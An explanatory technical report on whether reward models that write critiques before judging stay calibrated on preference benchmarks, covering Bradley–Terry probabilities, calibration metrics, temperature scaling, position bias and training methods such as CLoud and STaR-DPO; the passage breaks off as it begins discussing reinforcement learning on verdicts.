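# Can reward models use their own text generation without losing calibration on preference benchmarks?

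## What is a reward model, and how can it use text generation?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers of large language models (systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word) use reward models in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to rate every answer produced in training. This practice developed as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

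### Preference data and what it is for

Each record of preference data holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that somebody preferred. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how easily people can disagree about which answer is better. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. A labeller who wants exactly two species picks A, and one who wants a fuller answer picks B. For pairs like this, predicting a probability (say, that 60% of people would choose A) is more informative than predicting only the winner.

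Labellers often record how strongly they prefer one response over the other. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and eight-point scales without a tie option, but developers usually reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Meta used the strength of the preference in training for Llama 2, but stopped for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Some labels don't come from people. In mathematics, a correct solution can be labelled the winner and an incorrect one the loser, and some researchers let a stronger language model choose. A reward model trained on such labels predicts correctness or the stronger model's choices, and only indirectly what people like.

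Once trained, a reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to one prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the weights. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning generally also uses the size of the gaps between them.

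### From two rewards to a probability

Most reward models turn rewards into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for their rewards. The preference probability is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

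If answer A gets a reward of 1.2 and answer B gets 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. This probability depends only on the difference, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, and a single reward has no fixed meaning by itself.

Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, with $r_c$ the reward of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the loss is

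$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

and training minimises its average over the data set. If the labeller did choose A in the example, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37. If the labeller chose B, it is $-\log 0.31$, about 1.17. Larger gaps raise the stakes: a reward difference of 5 costs almost nothing when the favoured answer wins and about 5 when it loses. This asymmetry gives the model a reason not to claim more certainty than the labels support. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, accordingly treat the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward model's confidence, and they argue that it carries information which a plain count of correct choices misses. The point is easy to check on the example. Multiply both rewards by ten, to 12 and 4, and the winner stays the same, but the probability jumps from 69% to 99.97%.

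### The head that writes and the head that scores

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model. The last layer of a language model, the language-modelling head, converts the network's internal representation of the text so far into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace this layer with a reward head, typically a single linear layer that maps the representation at the end of the answer to one number. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes this replacement, and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) still builds its reward model this way. Many papers call the result a discriminative reward model.

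The swap takes little compute and gives exactly the number that training needs, but the model can no longer write. It has to judge an answer in one pass through the network, without writing out intermediate steps. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an error that such a model can miss. A school-level word problem states that two streaming services cost $10 a month *each*, with a 20% discount for taking both. The proposed solution overlooks "each" and charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. A discriminative model, which in this study estimates the probability that a solution is correct, gave the wrong solution 0.999. A model that wrote out a check of each step found the error, and its score, averaged over repeated checks, was 0.0015. The case was picked as an illustration, so it shows a kind of failure but not how often it happens.

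### Forms of generative reward model

Generative reward models use the language-modelling head, and the simplest of them produce only a verdict token, with no critique. Mahan and colleagues place the prompt and both answers in one text, ask which answer is better, and read off the probabilities of the tokens that stand for A and B. Suppose the head gives the token A a raw score of 2.0 and the token B a raw score of 1.5. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of A is $\sigma(2.0-1.5)$, about 62%. This is the same calculation as in Bradley–Terry, except that both raw scores come from a text containing both answers, so neither score depends on one answer alone. Zhang and colleagues apply the same method to single solutions, asking "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

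Another design lets the model write a critique but leaves the scoring to a reward head. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) put the reward head and the text-generation head on one network. In their small example, the prompt asks how to improve reward models, and the answer suggests better preference data and better preference models. The model first writes a critique saying that these suggestions are correct but that the answer leaves out generating critiques. The reward head then takes the prompt, answer and critique as input and outputs 0.379. To compare two answers, the model writes a critique and produces a reward for each, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies as before. This design is a hybrid because the model generates the critique as text but not the judgement. It fits the "semi-scalar" class that the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists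 alongside scalar and generative reward models.

Most of the reasoning reward models in this literature do everything in text: a critique, then a verdict token. For the ocean animals, one of Mahan and colleagues' trained models wrote that answer A lacks detail, that answer B names three species although the question asked for two, and that A is therefore more suitable. It closed with the letter A. The probability of that final letter now depends on the critique before it, and another critique of the same pair might have ended in B. So there are two quantities to keep apart. The single-critique probability is the preference probability read off after one particular critique. The averaged probability is its mean over many sampled critiques of the same pair:

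$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{A} \mid x, y_1, y_2, c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th critique. Zhang and colleagues compute the equivalent for "Yes", usually with 32 critiques. The two can lie far apart. For one incorrect algebra solution, the critique that they print ends in "No", yet the average came to 0.438, so a good many of the other critiques must have ended up favouring "Yes".

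The critique can also end in written scores, such as "Answer A: 8, answer B: 6". *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) compares three instructions: give scores only, give scores and then explain them, or analyse first and then give scores. Only in the last can the analysis affect the scores, because a language model writes from left to right and an explanation can't change a score that precedes it. Written scores rank the answers but don't give the probability that one is better, which is needed to measure calibration. Getting that probability requires either a rule for converting the gap between scores or sampling many critiques and counting how often each answer wins.

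### One answer at a time, or two together

These designs also differ in how many answers they evaluate at once, regardless of whether they generate text. A pointwise reward model scores each answer separately, while a pairwise model takes both together and outputs a preference. Scalar reward models are normally pointwise, and so is Ankner and colleagues' model. Mahan and colleagues' models are pairwise.

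Pointwise scoring takes one evaluation per answer, so ten answers need ten evaluations. The scores also rank answers consistently, because if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. Pairwise judging can reveal that one answer misses something the other has, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. *RewardAnything* (2025) counts 45 comparisons for ten answers. Pairwise verdicts can also form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, so the method in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) needs a step to repair them.

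The most troublesome property of pairwise judging is position bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for it by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict followed the content. Most of the language models it tested favoured the first answer. Some newer models are still biased, though they may favour the second answer instead. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran the swap on SummEval, a collection of text summaries, and counted the pairs on which a model's verdicts failed to follow the content. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them, and the first position both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, split much more evenly between the two positions.

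Models trained specifically to judge can also be sensitive to the order of the answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that answer order moved the score of RRM-7B, a reward model that reasons before its verdict, by 46.2 points on one instruction-following benchmark. For RM-R1-7B, another reasoning reward model, the largest shift the paper cites was 11.9 points. The shift for RRM-7B is larger than most differences between competing reward models, so a pairwise result deserves some suspicion if it doesn't state how the evaluation handled answer order.

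The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) does this with written scores, taking $k$ samples in each order and averaging all $2k$. (It calls the procedure "balanced position calibration", but this is not calibration in the sense used in this report.) Probabilities can be averaged the same way. If the model gives answer A 90% when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the corrected preference probability is 65%. Other researchers keep only the verdicts and declare a tie when the two orders disagree, which the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes as widely adopted. Both methods double the compute. *JudgeLM* (2023) argues that judging twice works around the bias without making the judge more reliable, and instead adds swapped copies of each pair to the training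 data.

The objection is partly valid for probabilities. If a model gives 99% to whichever answer comes first, averaging over both orders gives exactly 50% for every pair. That 50% contains no information about the answers, even though it looks like a prediction that people are evenly split. Pointwise judging, which scores each answer separately, doesn't fully avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that language models scoring single answers on a five-point rubric can favour a score because of its place in the list of options. Averaging over different orderings of the list improved agreement with human ratings only for models that started with a strong bias.

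### The question

Writing a critique before judging often makes a reward model more accurate, because it gives the model extra computation and evidence to use in its final judgement. But the critique already favors one answer by the time the model judges, so the resulting probability may reflect how firm the critique's conclusion was more than how people's preferences would split. Wang and colleagues claim that once a model reasons explicitly, the probabilities of its preference tokens "often collapse" and become poorly calibrated, meaning that they no longer match how often people prefer the answer. Their experiment compared ranking accuracy and reinforcement-learning results but did not measure calibration, so this claim is an inference for now. The question here is whether it holds, and whether a reward model can benefit from its own writing and stay calibrated, so that answers it gives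 a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred about 70% of the time.

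## What does it mean for a preference probability to be calibrated?

A preference probability is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome happens. Write $\hat p$ for the probability that a reward model gives to answer A, and $Y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if A wins the comparison and 0 if B wins. The model is calibrated when

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat p = c) = c \quad \text{for every value } c \text{ it outputs.}$$

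Calibration is a property of groups of pairs. A single pair can't show that a 70% prediction was wrong, just as one dry day can't show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong.

A model can be calibrated even if it assigns every pair the same probability. Good predictions also require resolution, which is how far the model's probabilities separate pairs that A usually wins from pairs that A usually loses.

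### The measures on ten pairs

Suppose a reward model judges ten (invented) pairs, giving A 60% on five of them and 10% on the other five.

| Pair | Probability of A | Winner | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | A | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.6 | A | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.6 | A | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.6 | B | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.6 | B | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.1 | A | 0.81 | 2.30 |
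| 7 | 0.1 | B | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.1 | B | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.1 | B | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.1 | B | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Mean | | | 0.205 | 0.609 |

The model's verdict is whichever answer has more than 50%, so it gets seven pairs right and its accuracy is 70%. The last two columns average to the Brier score and the log loss:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log\hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\big].$$

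Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69, which are useful baselines. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested two formulas for predicting people's preferences about an agent's behaviour, and the better one reached a log loss of 0.57 on 1,812 human preferences. Human choices are noisy enough that even a good model may not get far below 0.69.

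The expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. It sorts predictions into bins, compares the average prediction $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the observed frequency $\bar y_b$, and weights the gaps by the number of pairs $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|.$$

In the 60% group, A won three times out of five, so the gap is zero. In the 10% group, A won once out of five, which is 20%, so the gap is 0.10. The ECE is therefore 0.05.

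The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, but it splits cleanly. If all pairs in group $k$ share the prediction $p_k$, and A won a fraction $\bar y_k$ of them and a fraction $\bar y$ of all pairs, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

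For the ten pairs this gives 0.005 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.205. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, so no model can reduce it, and Brier scores from different data sets don't compare directly. (The split is exact here because each group has a single prediction. With bins that mix different predictions, it is approximate.)

One modified version of the model gives 0.99 wherever the original gives 0.6. Another gives 0.4 for every pair, which is the overall share of pairs that A won.

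| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 becomes 0.99 | 70% | 0.281 | 1.196 | 0.245 | 0.040 |
| Always 0.4 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |

The jump from 0.6 to 0.99 changes no verdict, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the model's Brier score and log loss are now worse than if it had answered 50% every time. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the two versions equally. Answering 50% every time gives a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing between answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of reward models that score the individual steps of a solution, warns that binned measures such as ECE can favour a model that has collapsed to one average prediction. ECE is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with a Brier score or log loss.

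ECE also depends on how the researcher computes it. With a single bin covering all ten pairs, the sharpened version's ECE drops from 0.245 to 0.145, because overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in the other. The order of the answers matters too. Many preference data sets store the winning answer first, so *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, counts every pair in both orders, with the label flipped. If the ten pairs above all had their winner in first place, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin, and the original model's ECE would be 0.37 instead of 0.05. Ten pairs are also far too few for a real test, since three wins in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

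### Whose preference, or which label?

With human preferences, the winner depends on whom you ask. A preference probability can therefore estimate either the share of people who prefer A or the chance that the verdict "A" matches a single gold label, such as the majority vote or an expert's decision.

When ten annotators split 7 to 3 in favour of response A, the right probability for A depends on what is being predicted. If it is the share of annotators who prefer A, the right answer is about 70%. If it is a gold label set by the majority vote of those same ten people, the right answer is 100%. If the gold label is instead the majority view of a larger population from which the ten were randomly sampled, the right answer is about 89%, assuming all population splits were equally likely beforehand.

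If 70% of annotators prefer a response, a prediction of 0.70 has an expected squared error of 0.21 against the vote of a randomly chosen annotator, and a prediction of 0.99 has an expected squared error of 0.29. Against the majority label, the squared error is 0.09 for 0.70 and almost zero for 0.99. The choice of label matters a good deal for models whose written reasoning makes their probabilities extreme, because a prediction of 0.99 is overconfident when scored against individual votes but nearly ideal when scored against the majority label.

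In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference probability should match the share of annotators who prefer the answer, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it. They object that training on majority labels erases minority views. They also show that, wherever people disagree, a judge that reports only 0 or 1 does worse than one that reports the true share under any strictly proper scoring rule (a score that is best, in expectation, only at the true probability), such as the Brier score or log loss. Their argument is convincing for questions of taste. But for a maths problem with one correct solution, a 70–30 split mostly shows that 30% of annotators made a mistake, so the chance of matching the correct label is more useful.

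Testing calibration to the vote share requires several votes per pair, which most data sets don't have. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, vote ten times on each test pair while playing randomly chosen personas. Their results show how well a judge can match that simulated population, but not whether real people would split the same way.

### Why the Bradley–Terry loss favours true probabilities

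The loss that trains a scalar reward model is the log loss applied to the Bradley–Terry probability. If a fraction $q$ of the labels for some kind of pair favour A, and the model predicts $p$, the expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of the expected log loss, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero exactly when $p = q$. For $q = 0.7$, predicting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61, predicting 0.5 gives 0.69, and predicting 0.99 gives 1.39. Training on this loss therefore moves the model's predictions towards the true rate, which is the population share if the labels come from individual annotators and the chance of matching the majority if they are majority labels.

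A reward model can only reach that rate if the Bradley–Terry formula fits how people choose. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions under which it would. Each answer has a fixed true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve. Sun and colleagues also argue that choosing good answers requires only ranking them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work. This is true for best-of-N sampling but less clear for reinforcement learning.

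A single reward still has no probabilistic meaning, because the loss constrains only the differences between rewards. This causes a problem for ensembles, which average several reward models and use the disagreement between their rewards as a sign of uncertainty. Two models can give the same probability for every preference while their rewards for the same response differ by 100. *RewardUQ* avoids this false disagreement by adding a term to the training loss that keeps rewards centred around zero.

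None of this guarantees calibration on new data. A large network can memorise individual labels, and once it ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all the rewards keeps lowering the training loss. Increasing the reward gap on every training pair from 2 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.007. But if the model picks the winner on only 70% of new pairs, the same increase raises its loss on those pairs from 0.73 to 1.51. Calibration can also fail when the data shifts, because a relationship between reward gaps and human choices that holds for one kind of answer may not hold for answers the model never saw in training.

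### How well calibrated are scalar reward models?

Early reward models were well calibrated, at least on familiar data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested scalar reward models, which it calls preference models, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using the training set-up from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The researchers grouped test pairs by the gap between the two rewards and checked how often people had chosen the higher-scoring answer. If a model is calibrated, that should happen in 73% of pairs with a gap of 1. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the predicted curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their reward gaps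 implied. The models typically saw each training pair only once, which probably limited memorisation.

The researchers restricted their claim to data like the training data, and found that the models became less calibrated at high scores. A separate test set shows how wrong the models can be when the data shifts. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The first is labeled as better, but the models strongly preferred the second. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer by hand, and the models had trained only on machine-written answers, which may explain the failure. Such confident errors were rare on that test set, and the largest model made three.

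Newer measurements are harder to compare because each defines the probability differently. *RewardUQ*, whose definition is closest to the one used here, trained reward models with several kinds of uncertainty estimate on about 62,000 preference pairs, then tested them on RewardBench, a preference benchmark. In a closer look at calibration for two base models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1. But the researchers had chosen the training settings partly for good calibration, considering only those with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data, so ordinary reward models may do worse. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident. The researchers suspect that larger models are more overconfident, which would explain why the models' combined score for accuracy and confidence improved less and less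 with size.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each prompt in the benchmark has four answers, one of them correct, and they turned the four rewards into a probability for each answer. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so accuracy can't replace a calibration measurement. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small error makes an answer to these tasks completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

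The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw reward by the sum of the four rewards, but Bradley–Terry rewards have to be exponentiated first. With only two responses, for example, rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 would give the first a probability of 75%, and adding 100 to both would lower it to 50.2%, although the model's preference is the same. Negative rewards could also produce negative probabilities. This may be only a notation error, but if the experiments used the printed formula, the measured ECE depends partly on an arbitrary constant added to the rewards.

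*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.267 for a Qwen-2.5-32B baseline on RewardBench, with 69.6% accuracy. Its own reward model of the same size, which predicts a distribution over quality ratings, reached 0.106 with 81.0% accuracy, and a version with further tuning reached 0.052 with 90.9%. Calibration and accuracy improved together, so these results don't suggest that improving one must worsen the other. However, the paper computes ECE after grouping ratings into bad, normal and good, so the figures measure the calibration of quality levels for single answers and are weaker evidence about the calibration of the probability that A beats B.

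These three recent studies score the models against a single correct label or quality level. None of them shows whether 30% of people would prefer the other response when a reward model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred.

### Temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities are consistently too extreme, the simplest repair is to shrink them all by the same factor. Temperature scaling works on the log-odds, $s = \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$. For a Bradley–Terry model, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out, the log-odds are simply the difference between the two rewards. The corrected probability is

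$$\hat p_T = \sigma(s/T),$$

where $T$ is a positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes it away. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs, which played no part in training. If held-out accuracy is 70% but the model always gives its favourite 99%, a temperature of about 5.4 turns every 99% into 70%.

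Temperature scaling can't change a verdict, since dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%. Li and colleagues tried it on the verdict-token probabilities of two language models. For Gemma-2-9B, ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.083 and the Brier score from 0.142 to 0.122, while agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.153, which is still large. Qwen's agreement rose from 73.8% to 74.0%, which rescaling alone can't cause. Rounding or the handling of ties may account for it.

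One reason error can remain is that the same temperature applies to every pair. In the sharpened version of the ten pairs, the predictions are 0.99 and 0.10. The best temperature is about 5.5, which turns 0.99 into 0.70 and 0.10 into 0.40. The first prediction is then much closer to the observed 60%, but the second is further from the observed 20%. ECE improves from 0.245 to 0.15, and resolution stays at 0.040.

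The more serious limit is that temperature scaling can't restore lost resolution. Judged against the verdicts, the original model was right on 60% of the pairs where it was unsure and 80% of the pairs where it was confident. If the model instead gives 99% to its favourite in all ten pairs, temperature scaling can lower every prediction to 70%, the overall accuracy. It can't recover which pairs were doubtful, because it gives equal inputs equal outputs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a version of Gemma-2-9B that they retrained with a Brier-based reward had a much better Brier score than the temperature-scaled version (0.095 against 0.122). Its ECE was slightly worse (0.088 against 0.083), so anyone comparing the two by ECE alone would have chosen the temperature-scaled version, the weaker judge.

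### Other things that papers call calibration

"Calibration" has several other meanings in this literature, so a paper can claim to calibrate a reward model without measuring any of the quantities above. Some researchers use the word for agreement with human ratings, or for removing a bias such as a preference for long answers. Thies and colleagues note that work on recommender systems uses it for matching predicted scores to the user's own hidden scores, which puts scores on a common scale. They also distinguish reward model calibration from the better-known question of whether a language model's confidence in its own answers is justified.

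The most confusing case is CHARM, because it does involve probabilities. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, found that reward models give some language models' answers higher scores than human votes justify. Their standard is Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different language models and vote. The votes produce Elo ratings, which imply an expected win rate between any two models:

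$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}},$$

where $O$ is the overvalued model and $R$ a reference model. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Zhu and colleagues had both models answer 20,000 prompts and scored the answers with a reward model. They then added one constant to all the overvalued model's rewards, choosing it so that the average Bradley–Terry probability matched the Elo win rate. The shifted scores decided which answer in each pair counted as the winner, and the reward model trained further on these new labels.

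Accuracy on RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, rose by an average of 0.74 points across five reward models. The largest gain was from 69.9% to 71.5%. The reward model whose predicted win rate started closest to the Elo figure lost 0.3 points, which fits the idea that the method corrects a specific bias. The tests measured benchmark accuracy and the match between predicted and Elo win rates, but not whether the probabilities for individual pairs were calibrated. A correct average doesn't imply that they were, because a reward model can average 64% by giving 64% on every prompt, or by giving 99% on about two thirds of them and close to zero on the rest.

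## How are reward models trained to write critiques, and what do they gain?

Writing critiques improves a language model's verdicts even without training as a reward model. Mahan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, to pick the better answer in pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference data set labelled by GPT-4. When the model gave only a verdict token, it picked the labelled winner 52.25% of the time, which is close to chance. When it wrote critiques first and the researchers took a majority vote over 32 of them, it reached 67.75%. Critiques alone don't replace training, though, since scalar models trained on UltraFeedback reached 73–74%.

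Preference data usually contain no correct critiques for a reward model to imitate. Researchers have instead trained reward models on critiques from a stronger model, trained them on their own critiques that led to the right verdict, or rewarded correct verdicts without directly supervising the critiques.

### Critiques from a stronger model

Critique-out-Loud (CLoud), a hybrid model published by Ankner and colleagues in August 2024, learns to write critiques from examples written by another model. It builds on Llama 3 and was tested mainly on RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dropped that benchmark because the top models had passed 95% and formatting revealed some of the preferred responses. CLoud is now mostly of historical interest, but its training recipe is still a clear example of how one network can learn both to write critiques and to score responses.

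A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, first chooses the winner of each pair and writes a critique of each answer. Training then has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the smaller language model to reproduce the large model's critiques.
2. Let the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every answer in the data set, and replace the large model's critiques with these.
3. Add a reward head and train the whole network on the new data, with one loss for the scores and another for the text.

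The joint loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+)-r(x,y^-,c^-)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $y^+$ is the winning answer, $y^-$ the losing one, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are their critiques. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, except that the reward head now reads the critique as well. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, is the negative log-probability of the critiques' tokens. It preserves the model's ability to write and discourages it from overfitting to the scores.

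The weight $\lambda$ balances the text loss against the preference loss, which can differ greatly in size. Suppose each critique has 100 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 60%. Summed over both critiques, the text loss is about 102, while a reward gap of 0.8 in the right direction gives a preference loss of 0.37. With a large $\lambda$, training would mostly improve the writing. Ankner and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by testing several values.

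CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 points higher than a scalar model's at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. The gain was smaller in best-of-16 sampling, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Its win rate against a 70-billion-parameter model rose by 1.84 points with the smaller CLoud model and 0.89 points with the larger one.

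Some of this gain may come from CLoud's additional training data. The scalar models learned only which answer the 405-billion-parameter model preferred, while CLoud also learned from that model's explanations. The same model also judged the ArenaHard comparisons. Fine-tuning a scalar model on the critiques, then having it score answers without writing any, would have helped separate the benefit of writing critiques from the benefit of training on them.

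Step 2 was essential. When Ankner and colleagues skipped it and trained the reward head on the large model's critiques, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 at 70 billion. The drop at 8 billion was larger than CLoud's advantage over the scalar model, so that version would have been about a point worse than the scalar model. In best-of-16 sampling, the losses (3.31 and 1.56 points) exceeded CLoud's gains at both sizes. This is probably because the head learned to score answers using the large model's polished critiques, but then had to use the smaller model's own.

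The paper reports accuracy and win rates but not calibration, although CLoud's rewards would have made it easy to measure.

### Critiques that led to the right verdict

Mahan and colleagues trained their main models without a stronger teacher. Their method adapts the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), an earlier technique for teaching language models to solve problems. The model writes critiques and verdicts for the training pairs, and the researchers check each verdict against the label. One version, STaR-SFT, fine-tunes the model only on the critiques whose verdicts match the label.

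STaR-DPO also learns from the failures. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that takes a better and a worse output and makes the better one relatively more likely. Here the better output is a critique $c_w$ with the right verdict $v_w$, and the worse is a critique $c_l$ with the wrong verdict $v_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_w,v_w)}{\pi_0(c_w,v_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_l,v_l)}{\pi_0(c_l,v_l)}\right).$$

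$\pi$ is the probability the model gives the whole output, $\pi_0$ is that probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to its starting point. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, but it compares two written evaluations. The probability in the formula isn't the preference probability the model later assigns through its verdict token.

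On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, STaR-DPO reached 73.9%, level with the scalar model and with a version of the generative model that gives a verdict without a critique. STaR-SFT reached only 67.4%, no better than before training. On RewardBench, which differs from the training data, STaR-DPO scored 81.9% and the version without critiques scored 78.9%. Most of that difference came from the safety category; the two were comparable on chat and reasoning.

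A second experiment used UltraInteract, a data set of mathematics, coding and logic problems. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, STaR-DPO scored 90.2%, while the models that don't write critiques scored about 94%. But on the reasoning part of RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, the version without critiques 70.8%, and the Bradley–Terry model below 50%.

A score below 50% is odd, because guessing at random would score about 50%. One possible explanation is a formatting cue that Wang and colleagues describe. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the winning answers put the result in a box and the losing ones put it after an "# Answer" heading, so a scalar model that had learned to prefer the losing format would fail systematically. If so, the result still favours critiques, since the cue did not mislead STaR-DPO, but we can infer little about other data from the size of the gap.

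Voting also inflates the generative scores somewhat, since each comes from a vote over 32 samples. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. If the RewardBench gain applies to STaR-DPO, a single critique would score about 78% on that benchmark, roughly the same as the version that writes no critique.

Their experiments with critiques from other sources agree with CLoud's. Training entirely on GPT-4's critiques gave 62.6% accuracy on UltraFeedback, lower than before training. Starting with GPT-4's critiques and then continuing with the model's own raised accuracy to 71.7%. Training on critiques from a model that already had the right answer worked well on held-out UltraFeedback pairs but generalised badly to RewardBench. So a reward model apparently needs to train on the kind of critique it will write.

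Mahan and colleagues report only accuracies, so it is unknown whether STaR-DPO is right about 70% of the time when its 32 votes split about 70–30.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Most newer generative reward models are trained with reinforcement learning. In RM-R1, Reward Reasoning Models and J1, the model writes its reasoning and is rewarded for reaching the right verdict. The simplest reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

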